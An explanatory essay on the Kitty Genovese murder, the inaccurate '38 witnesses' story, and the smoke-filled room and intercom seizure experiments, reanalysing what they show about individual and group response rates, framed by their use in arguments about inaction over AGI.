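# The smoke-filled room experiment, the bystander effect and inaction over AI

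## The Kitty Genovese murder and how bystander research began

The bystander effect is the finding that people are less likely to act in an emergency when others are present, or when they believe others are, than when alone. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published an early demonstration, in which they let smoke into a room and watched who reported it. Writers on AI risk cite that experiment to argue that people will likewise fail to respond to signs of approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work.

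Whether the experiment supports that argument depends on why people fail to act when others are present. The murder of Kitty Genovese, and a newspaper story about it that was mostly wrong, prompted research on that question.

### The murder and the front page

Kitty Genovese was 28 and managed a bar in Queens, New York. Shortly after three in the morning on March 13, 1964, she drove home to the Kew Gardens neighborhood. Winston Moseley, who had been driving around looking for a victim, followed her, caught her on Austin Street and stabbed her in the back. She screamed. A man in the apartment house opposite shouted at Moseley to leave her alone, and he ran off, moved his car and changed his hat. *Kitty, 40 Years Later* (Rasenberger, 2004) reports that Moseley told the police he had a feeling the man "would close his window and go back to sleep". While he was gone, Genovese got to her feet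 and made her way to a hallway at the back of her building. Moseley found her there, stabbed her again and sexually assaulted her. She died on the way to the hospital.

The New York Times first reported the murder in four paragraphs. Ten days later its metropolitan editor, A. M. Rosenthal, had lunch with the police commissioner, who mentioned 38 witnesses. Rosenthal assigned the story to the reporter Martin Gansberg that afternoon, and it ran on the front page on March 27. Gansberg wrote that for more than half an hour 38 respectable citizens "watched a killer stalk and stab a woman in three separate attacks", and that none of them telephoned the police while it went on. (The number in the headline was 37.) One neighbor's explanation, "I didn't want to get involved", became notorious.

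### What the neighbors saw and did

The court records contradict most of the details in that account. Manning, Levine and Collins (2007), in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, examined the trial transcripts and other legal papers. They also drew on the work of Joseph De May, a maritime lawyer who had lived in Kew Gardens for decades and researched the case as a hobby. Moseley attacked twice, not three times. The attack on the street was short. The longer and deadlier one took place indoors, out of sight of the apartment house across the road, so nobody at a window there could have watched for half an hour.

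Five neighbors testified at the trial, and three of them had seen Genovese and Moseley together. Irene Frost saw the two standing close, "not fighting or anything", and went back to bed. Robert Mozer saw a girl on her knees and a man kneeling over her. Andree Picq saw a man bending over a woman on the ground and, she thought, beating her. None of the three reported seeing a stabbing. The sounds they described were no clearer. Frost spoke of a shriek, but in Old Kew Gardens' *Excerpts from the Trial Transcript of People v. Moseley* Mozer describes a girl asking for help in a voice that "wasn't a scream" but was more like talk.

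Two other men clearly understood what was happening. Skoller (2004), who helped prosecute the case, described them at a forum on it in *Remarks of former Queens County, NY Assistant District Attorney, Charles Skoller*. Joseph Fink, the assistant superintendent of the building opposite, saw Genovese stabbed in the back, then went downstairs and went to sleep with a telephone beside his bed. Karl Ross, who lived up the stairs from the hallway, opened his door, saw the second attack and closed the door again. He phoned his girlfriend, who told him not to get involved, and then phoned a neighbor. The prosecutors did not call either man to testify because they feared the jury would be so disgusted with the two men that it might spare Moseley the death penalty.

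The famous figure of 38 witnesses is far too high for people who saw the attacks, though it may be too low for people who heard something. On his local history website, Old Kew Gardens, De May counts three people who have been publicly identified as having seen either attack in progress: Fink, Picq and Ross. Skoller's investigation found no more than half a dozen eyewitnesses to the attack on the street. According to The New Inquiry's *Don't Look Now*, police records put the number who saw or heard something at 33. Skoller, who spoke to at least twenty of the neighbors, believes that more than 38 people heard the screams.

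Some witnesses did act, and Mozer's shout drove Moseley away. It is less clear whether anyone called the police at that point. Michael Hoffman, who was 15 then and later became a New York police officer, swore in a 2003 affidavit that his father had called after the first attack, and other residents have made similar claims. New York had no 911 number yet, officers did not always welcome calls to the local station, and De May suspects that they ignored some calls and never recorded them. Manning and colleagues are right not to rely on these recollections, because people accused across the country of letting a neighbor die had a strong motive to remember a call, whether or not anyone made one.

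The evidence about Sophia Farrar is much firmer. She was the neighbor Ross called, and she went straight to the hallway without knowing what she would find. She held Genovese until help arrived. According to Skoller, Farrar phoned the police before she left her apartment. According to *The urban legend of Kitty Genovese and the 38 witnesses* (2020), a Los Angeles Times column published after Farrar's death, she yelled for a neighbor to phone them.

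The New York Times was slow to acknowledge the errors in its account. When Moseley died in 2016, the paper's obituary, which also ran in the Bend Bulletin as *His killing of Genovese shocked the nation* (2016), conceded that the portrayal of 38 fully aware and unresponsive witnesses was "erroneous", and that two people had called the police after the attack. The obituary also gave Farrar's age as 70, when she was in her thirties. The same year, the paper added an editor's note to the 1964 article, warning that later reporting had "called into question significant elements of this account". Rosenthal never accepted the criticism, and told Rasenberger in 2004 that there may have been 38 witnesses or 39, but the picture as a whole was sound.

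The corrected story is smaller but still ugly. Many people heard a woman in trouble, and at least two men knew what was happening to her. Fink went to bed, and Ross put off calling the police. Skoller thinks a call during the first attack would have saved her life, since Moseley inflicted the worst wounds later, in the hallway. A textbook caption, Macmillan's *The Murder Scene*, claims that "the essential story is true" because many people heard the screams and nobody stepped forward. Many people did hear them, but Farrar stepped forward.

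Even the worst conduct that night doesn't fit well with the lesson psychologists drew from it. Ross was not part of a crowd of onlookers, since nobody else could see into the hallway, and by De May's account he was drunk. Most of the people at the windows were half awake, on a street with a rowdy bar, and were trying to work out whether anything was wrong, rather than deciding whether to help a murder victim.

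### From apathy to the situation

In the 1960s few people doubted the account of 38 witnesses, and the public argument was about what was wrong with them. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) lists some of the explanations offered by preachers, professors and commentators: moral decay, alienation and the dehumanizing effect of cities. Rosenthal's word was apathy. In all of these explanations, the cause lay within the witnesses and their number was a coincidence. Rosenthal wrote that, by happenstance, all 38 had done what each one alone might have done on any night.

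Latané (2014), in *The "Myth" of Kitty Genovese*, recalls that he, Darley and their colleagues designed their experiments to test whether the number of witnesses, which had made the story so sensational, had also contributed to their inaction. This was a better question than whether the witnesses were apathetic, partly because psychologists can answer it in a laboratory. They can randomly assign people to face the same emergency alone or with others, although they cannot randomly make people callous. If people act less often when others are present, a difference in character is a poor explanation, because random assignment will have spread callous and kind people across both conditions.

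Latané uses Moseley's arrest to illustrate how circumstances affect bystanders. Five days after the murder, a man in another part of Queens saw Moseley carrying a television out of a house and asked what he was doing. Moseley said he was helping the people move. The man did not believe him and checked with a second neighbor. Between them, they called the police and disabled Moseley's car. Latané argues that people in similar neighborhoods behaved so differently because of their circumstances, such as fewer people being at home in the daytime, and not because of their moral character. That may be right, but the anecdote cannot show it, because a daytime burglary by a suspect who stops to answer questions is also far easier to recognize than a scream at three in the morning.

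Darley and Latané opened their 1968 paper by presenting the 38 witnesses as fact, but their results don't depend on the story, as Manning and colleagues expressly say. Manning and colleagues instead criticize how the story shaped the questions psychologists went on to ask. They found it in all ten popular textbooks they checked, seven of which gave it its own text box, subsection or picture, and they argue that its moral about the dangers of groups made researchers slow to look for ways groups lead people to help. They also cite the psychologist Frances Cherry's objection that the experimenters, by concentrating on the number of bystanders, left out the fact that a man was attacking a woman.

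### Five steps to helping

In their 1970 book *The Unresponsive Bystander*, Latané and Darley broke the act of helping into five steps. Suppose a shopper walks past a small child who is crying alone near the exit of a supermarket. Before the child gets any help, the shopper has to:

1. Notice the event. This means looking up from the phone and picking out the crying from the rest of the noise.
2. See it as an emergency. A lost child looks much like a sulking child whose father is one aisle away.
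3. Take responsibility. The store has cashiers, a guard and twenty other customers, any of whom could deal with it.
4. Decide what to do. The shopper could stay with the child, look for the parent or fetch the staff.
5. Do it. Even now the shopper may hang back, because a stranger who takes a child by the hand can look bad to everyone watching.

A failure at any step leaves the child crying, and someone watching from across the store can't tell which step failed. This made it easy to blame apathy. By her own testimony, Frost never got past step two, while Fink got past it but went to bed instead of helping.

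Other people can interfere at several of these steps in different ways. In this research, *social influence* means taking other people's calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. A customer who sees others strolling past, for example, may infer that the child is probably fine. This inference is often sensible, since the others may have seen the father.

The inference fails when people are only pretending to be calm. In *pluralistic ignorance*, people privately share a worry, hide it, and mistake each other's silence for a lack of worry. Each customer glances at the child, sees that the others look calm, and acts calm too.

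*Audience inhibition* is holding back for fear of looking foolish or frightened in front of others. Latané used "public cautiousness" for much the same thing in his 2014 letter. Its effect is strongest at step five. It also contributes to pluralistic ignorance, because people who fear looking silly have a good reason to hide their worry.

*Diffusion of responsibility*, which belongs to step three, is feeling less obliged to act because others could act instead. Darley and Latané noted that blame is also shared, so each person bears less of it for doing nothing. They added that a bystander who cannot see the others may assume one of them has already called for help, making a second call redundant.

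These processes need different conditions, which helps experimenters separate them. Social influence works only on a bystander who can see or hear how the others are reacting. Audience inhibition requires that the others can observe the bystander. Diffusion requires only that the bystander knows the others exist. Researchers therefore distinguish *full communication*, in which bystanders can see or talk to each other, from *restricted communication*, in which they know of each other but are cut off, as in separate rooms. On Latané's account, only diffusion should operate under restricted communication.

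Darley and Latané thought the neighbors in the Genovese case had only restricted knowledge of each other's reactions, because they could see lights and figures in other windows but could not tell what anyone was doing about the attack. Stalder (2008), in *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, points out that Mozer's shout complicates this, since anyone who heard it knew how at least one other person was reacting. They may also have concluded that the shout had worked, since, as Manning and colleagues observe, the attacker ran off and Genovese got up and walked away.

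### One person's chances and the group's

In a 2004 article, Rasenberger summarized the early experiments as showing that the more bystanders there are, the smaller the chance that any of them will intervene, so Genovese would have been better off with one witness than with 38. This is a common mistake. The bystander effect is about how likely each person is to act, and the chance that at least one person helps the victim can rise even as each person's likelihood of acting falls. Stalder finds the two confused in articles and undergraduate textbooks, some of which define the bystander effect solely as a lower chance that the victim gets help.

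It helps to have separate names. The *individual response rate* is the share of single bystanders who act. The *group response rate* is the share of groups in which at least one person acts. Darley and Latané gave the link between them in a footnote. Suppose that n people witness an emergency and that each acts with probability p, independently of the rest. Each person fails to act with probability 1 − p, so all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one person acts is whatever remains:

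1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a person alone helps half the time, and the presence of three others cuts this to 20 percent. That is a large bystander effect, but if the four act independently, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.8^4, or about 59 percent, so the victim is a little better off with the group. If the others' presence cut each person's chance to 10 percent, the group's figure would be 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34 percent, and the victim would be better off with a single witness. The break-even point is about 16 percent each for four people and under 2 percent each for 38.

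The claim about AGI could also mean either that most people will do nothing or that nobody will raise the alarm. A low individual response rate is evidence only for the first.

The formula assumes that bystanders act independently, which is a fair assumption for people in separate rooms. People who can see each other tend to copy each other, and then the formula overestimates the victim's chance of getting help. If the four bystanders copied one another perfectly, so that either all of them helped or none did, the victim would get help 20 percent of the time, not 59 percent.

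## The smoke-filled room experiment

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) tested whether other people's calm would stop someone from treating a possible fire as a fire. The bystanders sat in one room, where they could see each other, and a fire would have endangered them as much as anyone else.

People in public generally try to look composed, so Latané and Darley predicted pluralistic ignorance among strangers in a smoky room before they ran the experiment. That prediction matters later, when they explain the results.

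### The waiting room

The experimenters telephoned male students who lived on the Columbia University campus and invited them to an interview about life at an urban university. Students who turned up went to a waiting room and started filling in a questionnaire, following instructions on a sign. After they had finished two pages, smoke began to come through a small vent in the wall.

The smoke was titanium dioxide, a fine white powder that the experimenters made by passing damp air through liquid titanium tetrachloride. The reaction also gives off hydrogen chloride, which stings the eyes and throat, so the smoke caused real discomfort even though there was no fire. It kept coming in irregular puffs, and by the end of a full session participants had trouble seeing.

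Observers behind a one-way window noted when a student first saw the smoke. This moment was easy to spot because people gave a slight start. The experimenters then measured whether he left the room and reported the smoke within six minutes. Opening a window did not count. If nobody had reported the smoke by then, they ended the session.

Twenty-four students faced the smoke alone. Ten others each sat with two *confederates*, actors posing as participants for the experimenters. The confederates glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went back to their questionnaires, and if the student spoke to them, they mumbled "I dunno". The last 24 students sat in eight groups of three. They were all *naive participants*, real participants who did not know what the experiment was about, and almost all were strangers to each other.

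The groups with confederates show how people react when the others in the room are certain to stay calm. The groups made up entirely of naive participants are the more interesting test, because nobody had told anyone to sit still.

### Who reported the smoke

A student on his own usually behaved sensibly. He looked up, hesitated, went over to the vent, sniffed the smoke or put a hand in it, and then walked out and calmly told someone. More than half of the lone students reported the smoke within two minutes of noticing it, and three-quarters did so within four.

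Only one of the ten students who sat with confederates reported the smoke. The other nine coughed, rubbed their eyes, waved the smoke away and carried on with the questionnaire. Three of the 24 people in the naive groups reported it, each from a different group, and only one did so in the first four minutes.

| Who was in the room | Who reported | Share | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 18 of 24 people | 75% | 53% to 90% |
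| One person with two passive confederates | 1 of 10 people | 10% | 0.3% to 45% |
| Three naive participants | 3 of 8 groups | 38% | 9% to 76% |

The last column gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with each count. If the true rate were at the bottom of the first range, there would be only a 2.5 percent chance of 18 or more of the 24 people reporting the smoke, and if it were at the top, there would be the same chance of 18 or fewer reporting it. The ranges are so wide that the true rate for people sitting with confederates could be close to zero or close to half.

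The first two rows show individual response rates and the third shows a group response rate, so it would be a mistake to set 75 percent directly against 38 percent and call the gap the bystander effect. If the three members of a group acted independently, and each reported the smoke as often as a lone student did, the share of groups with at least one reporter would be:

1 − (1 − 0.75)^3 = 1 − 0.25^3 ≈ 0.984

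If people in a group did not affect each other, someone would have reported the smoke in over 98 percent of the groups, or practically all eight. Someone did in only three. The experimenters used the 98 percent as a baseline and had predicted that the real groups would fall short of it. An article on Gizmodo, a technology website, wrongly presents it as an overestimate by the scientists.

The shortfall is large enough to hold up despite the small samples. Even if the true reporting rate for people alone was only 53 percent, the bottom of its range, someone would report the smoke in about 90 percent of groups whose members acted independently. That is well above 76 percent, the top of the range for the real groups. The comparison with confederates also holds up. If company made no difference, the probability of a difference at least that extreme would be about 0.0015 by Fisher's exact test,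 a standard method for small counts. It would be hard to argue that company had no effect in that room, but the size of the effect is less certain.

The evidence is weaker for the stronger claim that three people together are less likely to report smoke than one person alone. Of the students tested alone, 18 of 24 reported the smoke, compared with 3 of 8 groups. The same test gives a p-value of about 0.09 for this difference, which most psychologists would not count as significant. Latané and Darley relied on speed here, and found that groups took significantly longer to report the smoke than lone students did. But Stalder reanalyzed a large set of later experiments and found that when bystanders could see or talk to each other, the victim's chance of getting help did not change with the size of the group. So the smoke study is good evidence that each person in a group is less likely to act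 than someone alone, but only fair evidence that a building is safer with one person in the waiting room than with three.

Latané and Darley also asked whether real strangers held each other back as strongly as the actors did. If each of three people had the same 10 percent chance of reporting the smoke as participants sitting with actors, someone would have reported it in 27 percent of groups. The observed rate of 38 percent was not significantly different, but with eight groups, only a huge difference would have been significant.

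### Noticing the smoke

The experimenters were surprised to find that people in company were slower even to notice the smoke. Sixty-three percent of the lone students noticed it within five seconds, against 26 percent of those with others in the room. The median time was under five seconds for people alone and 20 seconds for the first naive participant to notice it in company. This is a failure at noticing, the first of the five steps to helping, which comes before interpreting the event.

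Latané and Darley attributed the groups' delay in noticing the smoke to manners. Students on their own gazed idly around the room between questions, while those in groups kept their eyes on their papers, probably to avoid staring at each other. Grace (2021), in *Beyond Fire Alarms*, a long essay on the experiment and its use by writers on AI, finds this plausible but wonders whether people may also avoid looking for signs of trouble when everyone in their group seems to agree that things are fine. The experiment can't show whether this happened. The delay does not explain the main result, because the six minutes began only when someone had noticed the smoke.

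### What the people who stayed believed

After six minutes, an interviewer came to fetch the students, apologized for the wait and asked whether they had any difficulty with the questionnaire. Most of them then mentioned the smoke.

Students who had reported the smoke said they weren't sure it was a fire, but thought it looked odd enough to check. Students who had not reported it were also unsure what it was, but all said they had ruled out a fire. Many took it for steam or vapor from the air conditioning. Several thought it was smog that the experimenters had let in to imitate city life. Two students from different groups suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly, and neither seemed bothered by the idea. Some decided it must be part of an experiment.

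Latané and Darley concluded that social influence had kept these people from completing step two, seeing the event as an emergency. On this account, a student who stayed in his seat believed there was no emergency because the people around him looked untroubled, and he was behaving reasonably given that belief.

Latané and Darley considered two other explanations. Having company might make people less afraid, as earlier experiments on humans and rats had suggested, or make them feel better able to cope with a fire. Or the students might have been frightened and hidden it. Latané and Darley compared this to a game of "Chicken", and thought it plausible for American male undergraduates, who were expected to be brave and stoical. They rejected both ideas because the students had said in interviews that there was no fire, rather than that the fire didn't worry them or that they were willing to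 sit it out.

They argued that diffusion of responsibility did not explain the results either. A bystander may leave saving a stranger to others, but it is hard to see how their presence makes him less responsible for saving himself.

### Problems with that reasoning

The case against diffusion of responsibility is the weakest part of the argument. The experimenters recorded whether students reported the smoke, not whether they escaped it, and one report would have been enough for everyone in the building. A student who thought somebody ought to tell the secretary could therefore have left it to one of the other two. Latané and Darley reply that diffusion would not explain why so many people came up with harmless explanations for the smoke. That is a fair point, but it again relies on the interviews.

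The interviews are not strong evidence of what the students thought about the smoke. Almost all of the students also said they had paid little or no attention to the other people in the room. Latané and Darley rejected this, with good reason given their results, but accepted what the same students said about the smoke. This is defensible, since people can know what they concluded without knowing what led them to it. But a student who had spent six minutes worrying about a fire, and had kept quiet for fear of looking silly, would be unlikely to admit that to an interviewer straight afterwards and would say instead that he had thought it was steam.

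Grace's subtler objection is that a wish not to look scared might affect how someone interprets an ambiguous sign in the first place. A student might then sincerely believe that the smoke is steam, partly because the alternative would be embarrassing. If so, researchers cannot distinguish hidden fear from social influence by asking people what they thought.

There is also a tension between Latané and Darley's explanation and their prediction. In the confederate condition, the actors were told to stay calm. Nobody in the naive groups had such instructions, and students like these usually reported the smoke when they were alone, so the misleading calm in those groups needs another explanation. Before the experiment, Latané and Darley explained it by saying that people try to look composed in public, which is very close to the wish to hide fear that they rejected afterwards. They could have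 explained the calm without this wish, because lone students hesitated too, and a hesitating person can look calm. But they did not make that argument, and they soon gave embarrassment a larger part. Millard (2022), in *Double Exposure*, a history of social psychology on film, quotes the summary they gave when they accepted an award for the research in 1969. It stresses how embarrassing people find it to look flustered or overly concerned in public.

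Even on the 1968 evidence, then, embarrassment and social influence look more like partners than rivals.

### Whether the groups made a mistake

Grace points out that the groups did not necessarily respond worse than the lone students. Three people have more information than one, and a person alone may overreact. The students who stayed were correct that there was no fire.

Deferring to the two confederates was reasonable enough, because calm people often know something. In the naive groups, though, the others' calm was much weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose a student wonders whether his two companions know that the smoke is harmless. If they do, they will stay in their seats. If they know no more than he does and decide independently, each will stay about a quarter of the time, as lone students did, so both will stay only one time in sixteen. Seeing both of them stay should then raise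 the odds that they know by a factor of 16.

But they were not judging independently. Of the 21 people in the naive groups who never reported the smoke, 15 sat with two others who never reported it either. On those figures, two motionless companions should multiply the odds that the smoke was harmless by only 21/15, or 1.4. A student who treated the other two as independent judges would have been far too reassured.

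Grace also doubts that fear has much to do with it. Grace suggests it would feel just as awkward to leave a room full of people doing a questionnaire because hundred-dollar bills seemed to be falling outside the window. Perhaps walking out amounts to asking the others to follow, and people dread being ignored. One way to test this against hidden fear would be to let people say "I'm just an unreasonably cautious person" as they leave. That should make leaving easier if the problem is seeming to lead the group, and harder if it is looking frightened. Grace's evidence is introspection, so this is more a suggestion for an experiment than a finding.

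### Faces, blindness and drink

Later experimenters changed what bystanders could learn from each other. In *Do Groups Always Inhibit Individuals' Responses to Potential Emergencies?*, Darley, Teger and Lewis (1973) did this by seating some pairs of students face to face and others back to back. The students were drawing, either alone or in pairs, when they heard a crash and a workman's cries from nearby. Ninety percent of the lone students responded, as did 80 percent of the face-to-face pairs, but only 20 percent of the back-to-back pairs did.

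Diffusion of responsibility cannot explain why students who sat face to face did much better than students who sat back to back, since each student in both groups had one other person to leave the job to. Audience inhibition should have made the face-to-face students do worse, because they were easier to watch. But they could see the other person's startled face before he had time to compose it, while students who sat back to back knew only that the other person had said and done nothing.

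This supports Latané and Darley's view that people hold back because of how they interpret the event. It also shows that being with others need not mislead people if they can see each other's real reactions. Those reactions were hard to see in the smoke study because the smoke made no sudden noise, so people noticed it at different moments, and they were looking at their questionnaires.

Ross and Braband (1973), in *The Cue Value of a Blind Person*, used a confederate who posed as blind. When odorless smoke entered the room, students with him responded much as they did alone. When the emergency was a scream from outside, which he could hear, his failure to react made them less likely to respond. He could not watch the student in either case, so fear of being seen is a poor explanation for the difference. The student could learn something from his calm about the scream, but not about the smoke.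 Diffusion of responsibility is harder to exclude, because nobody could expect a blind man to report smoke he could neither see nor smell, so only the student could be responsible for reporting it.

Both experiments favor social influence as the explanation, but neither rules out embarrassment in other settings, and a study in bars suggests that embarrassment matters there. In *Booze, Bars, and Bystander Behavior*, an experimenter knocked over a canister of 20 breathalyzer mouthpieces and slowly began picking them up. Some visitors sat alone at the table, and others sat with two male confederates who looked up and then went back to their questionnaires, much like the actors at Columbia. People who had been drinking helped faster in company. It was obvious that the mouthpieces had spilled, so people could learn little about what had happened from the confederates' calm, and one plausible explanation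 is that drink made people less self-conscious. However, the experimenters measured how much people had drunk rather than assigning them to drink, so the drinkers may have differed from the others in other ways.

*Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (2026) suggests that the process behind bystanders' inaction probably depends on the kind of emergency. It also notes that the bystander effect is most common when a situation is ambiguous and not physically dangerous, which would make sense if social risk matters more than physical risk. An explanation that varies with the emergency seems better than Latané and Darley's attempt to explain the smoke experiment by one process. Later researchers have shown that other people's reactions can change how someone interprets an emergency, but not that this was the only thing that kept the Columbia students in their chairs.

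### Reruns and replications

Psychologists ran many follow-ups to the early studies, but mostly by inventing new emergencies. *Dirty mirror or focal lens* (Perry, 2016), a thesis on journalism and psychology, reports that within fifteen years Darley could count 100 different kinds of emergency. Researchers had workmen fall off ladders in a shower of broken glass and fake blood, had people collapse on the subway, and staged brawls in university corridors at night. This variety helps show whether the bystander effect is general, but it is much less useful for checking whether 38 percent is roughly right for three strangers and a smoking vent.

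The same goes for *Bystander Effect*, a review chapter by Barleben and O'Mahony from FORRT, an organization that promotes reproducible research. They judge the effect robust based on pooled studies and *conceptual replications*, which test the same idea with a different procedure. None of the follow-ups they describe repeats the smoke study.

The closest thing to a repeat is a filmed rerun of part of the experiment by the psychologist Dominic Abrams. In the film, a lone participant jumps up to investigate, while participants sitting with actors stay put. An alarm is ringing, but it makes no obvious difference. When Grace asked about the film, Abrams said that it was a genuine experiment with real participants, but that he and his colleagues never wrote it up. He recalled that they had also tested groups of three naive participants, who do not appear in the film, and that people were always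 slower to react when they were not alone.

This is an anecdote because it has no numbers, as Grace more or less says, but it is revealing. A woman who had stayed in her seat explained that she "was looking for some sort of reaction from someone else" and had needed prodding. She describes doing what Latané and Darley thought the Columbia students had done, though those students denied paying attention to the others. Grace also notes that the people who stay do not all look relaxed, which fits hidden worry better than a settled belief that the smoke is harmless.

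Millard notes that the bystander experiments have proved well suited to restaging in documentaries, where commentators can discuss the findings. These films keep the smoke-filled room experiment famous but add little to the evidence for it, since producers choose what to show.

Evidence from real fires offers some support but is hard to interpret. Ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester in 1979, all of them in the restaurant. Grace quotes an evacuation expert who said that diners who could see and smell the smoke and hear the alarms thought they had time to finish their meals. Grace is unsure how well supported this explanation is. Even if it is right, people who have paid for lunch have a reason to stay that is unrelated to the calm of the other diners.

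There appears to be no *preregistered* replication of the smoke study, in which researchers publicly commit to their methods and analysis before collecting data. To measure the group response rate to within about ten percentage points, researchers would need roughly 90 groups of three, or 270 people, compared with Latané and Darley's 24 people. They would also need participants who would take the smoke seriously. Gizmodo remarks that most people in psychology experiments today expect some kind of trick, and anyone who had heard of this experiment would recognize the smoke as part of the study.

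## The seizure heard over an intercom

In the smoky waiting room, a student might have stayed seated because the others looked calm, or because one of them could report the smoke instead. Darley and Latané separated these explanations in another 1968 experiment by placing each participant alone in a room. Participants believed that other people were listening to the same emergency, but could not see or talk to them. Any effect of those listeners therefore had to come from the participant's belief that they were there.

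### A discussion between strangers

Seventy-two students from introductory psychology courses at New York University took part, 59 of them women. An assistant led each student along a corridor to a small room and gave them headphones with a microphone attached. Over the intercom, the experimenter explained that the group would discuss the personal problems of college students in a high-pressure city. The experimenter said that, to avoid embarrassment, the students would stay anonymous in separate rooms and the experimenter would not listen in. The other voices were recordings, and the promise not to listen removed the person obviously in charge from the scene.

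Each speaker had about two minutes, and only one microphone was on at a time. A male student went first. He said he was struggling to adjust to New York and to his studies, then hesitantly admitted that he sometimes had seizures, mostly when he was working hard or had exams. The other voices described their own problems, and the real participant spoke last.

When his turn came again, the first student made a few calm remarks and then grew louder and less coherent. He stammered that he needed help, said he was going to die, choked and went quiet. People who judged the tape thought he was clearly breaking down by about 70 seconds in. His microphone went dead at 125 seconds.

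Because every other microphone was off, the participant could not ask what anyone else was doing or infer it from their silence. She could walk out and find the assistant at the end of the corridor, as everyone who left the room did. The experimenters timed how long she took to come out, counting from the start of the fit, and stopped the session if she was still in the room after six minutes.

### Who went for help

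For the main comparison, the experimenters used only women and varied how many people each one thought could hear the victim.

| Listeners, including the participant | Participants | Responded by the end of the fit | Exact 95% interval | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 55% to 98% | 52 seconds |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 41% to 80% | 93 seconds |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 9% to 61% | 166 seconds |

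Every participant who believed she was the only listener eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62 percent of those who believed four others were listening. Nobody who was still in her room three minutes after the seizure came out later, so a longer session would probably have produced few extra reports.

The effect of four other listeners is fairly secure, despite the small samples. The effect of a single other listener is less certain, because Darley and Latané found that women with one fellow listener did not respond significantly more slowly than women with none. Women in the larger groups said afterwards that they had been aware of the others but that this had not affected what they did. The Columbia students had said much the same about the other people in the smoke-filled room.

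### The victim's chances

These are individual response rates. Put into the group formula, they give the victim's chances of getting help by the end of the fit:

- One listener: 0.85
- Two listeners: 1 − (1 − 0.62)^2 = 1 − 0.38^2 ≈ 0.86
- Five listeners: 1 − (1 − 0.31)^5 = 1 − 0.69^5 ≈ 0.84

The victim would have been about equally well off with one listener, two or five. Each of five listeners is far less likely to act than a sole listener, but here their number almost exactly makes up for this. By the end of the session, a sole listener was certain to have reported the seizure, and the chance that at least one of five had reported it was 1 − 0.38^5, or about 99 percent.

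The first minute looks much worse for the larger group. By 45 seconds, about half of the sole listeners had gone for help, while nobody who believed four others were listening had done so. If five real listeners had all behaved that way, the victim would still have had no help by then. A minute's delay could matter a great deal to someone who is choking, though it might not matter much to someone with a broken ankle.

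The calculation combines students who heard the seizure in separate sessions. That is reasonable for listeners in separate rooms, but the inputs are uncertain. The 31 percent comes from four women out of 13. With five listeners, the victim's chance of getting help by the end of the fit would be 38 percent if the true rate were at the bottom of its range and 99 percent if it were at the top. "About equally well off" is the best guess from these data, but they can't rule out a large difference either way.

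Groups in the smoke study were less likely than single people to report the smoke, even by the end. Only three of the 24 students in those groups reported it, against three-quarters of those alone, and having three times as many people in the room did not make up for such a steep fall. (The count slightly exaggerates the fall, because once one student had reported the smoke, the other two had no need to.) A woman's chance of responding to the seizure fell less with four unseen listeners than a man's chance of reporting smoke fell with two visible companions. The two emergencies differed in other ways too, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that watching calm people holds a bystander back more than merely knowing that others are there.

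### How clear the emergency was

After revealing the deception, the experimenters gave participants a list of 15 thoughts and asked which had crossed their minds during the fit. Of 65 people, 26 ticked "I didn't know exactly what was happening", 20 ticked that it must be some sort of fake, and 18 that they hadn't known what to do. Hardly anyone ticked any of the other 12 thoughts.

This is a lot of doubt for an experiment in which, according to Darley and Latané, almost everyone believed the fit was real. They excluded only two people for disbelieving it. But the ticks came from people who had just learned that the fit was faked, and those who had done nothing about it had a motive to remember being doubtful. Participants' remarks during the fit, when they thought nobody could hear them, are better evidence. Many said something like "My God, he's having a fit", and several wondered aloud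 what to do.

*The Effect of the Presence of Others on Bystander Intervention* (Bickman, 1969), a dissertation that followed up the seizure study, argues that this kind of doubt is a natural part of emergencies and not just a flaw of laboratory experiments. People find it easier to believe that a noise in the street comes from a drunk than from a murder. That seems right, though a listener could also be quite sure that the man in the study needed help without knowing exactly what was wrong with him, since he had asked for it several times.

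Everyone heard the same fit, so its ambiguity alone cannot explain why the larger groups responded less. It might have contributed, though, because the victim mentioned his seizures in the opening turn and a larger group took longer to get back to him. The fit came about two minutes after his turn ended when only the participant spoke in between, but about ten minutes after when she and four others did. After listening to four other people's troubles, she might have forgotten the warning. However, the thoughts people ticked did not differ significantly between groups of different sizes, and changing the order of speakers in the largest group had no noticeable effect on how quickly people responded. Both findings count against this explanation, but there were too few participants for either to be conclusive.

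### Whether the other listener could help

A better test of diffusion of responsibility would keep the number of listeners the same and change what they could do. Bickman did this with 135 women at Brooklyn College, who thought they were in a study of telepathy. Most believed two other students were connected to them by intercom. Partway through, one of these students cried out that a bookcase was falling on her. There was a scream, a crash and then nothing more from her. Some participants believed the remaining student was in a nearby cubicle, while others believed she was in a different building, too far away to fetch the experimenter.

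If people hold back because someone else might help, they should not hold back because of a listener in another building, and mostly they didn't. Within a minute, 72 percent of participants had gone for help when the other listener was far away, compared with 50 percent when she was nearby. Ten percent never went when she was far away, compared with 23 percent when she was nearby. Her location made little difference to what participants thought had happened. When the other listener was far away, 75 percent believed the victim was hurt, compared with 65 percent when she was nearby, a gap that could easily be chance. This places the effect at step three, taking responsibility, rather than step two, seeing the event as an emergency.

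Bickman also varied what the other listener said after the crash. When she was far away and said nothing, participants went for help about as quickly as people who were alone, though with only 15 people per group, the study could have missed a modest difference. When she cried out from far away that the victim must be hurt, 80 percent of participants went within 20 seconds, compared with about half of those who were alone. So people can respond faster when another listener sounds alarmed but is too far away to help.

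The reasons people gave for not helping fit this picture fairly well. Fourteen participants with a nearby listener never went for help, and six of them said they had expected her to tell the experimenter. None of the six non-helpers with a faraway listener said this. But the most common reason in both groups was fear of ruining the experiment, so some of the inaction in these studies comes from the laboratory setting. People who hear a neighbor through a wall have no experiment to ruin, which makes the overall rates hard to apply to real life. Still, that fear can't easily explain the difference between having a nearby listener and a faraway one.

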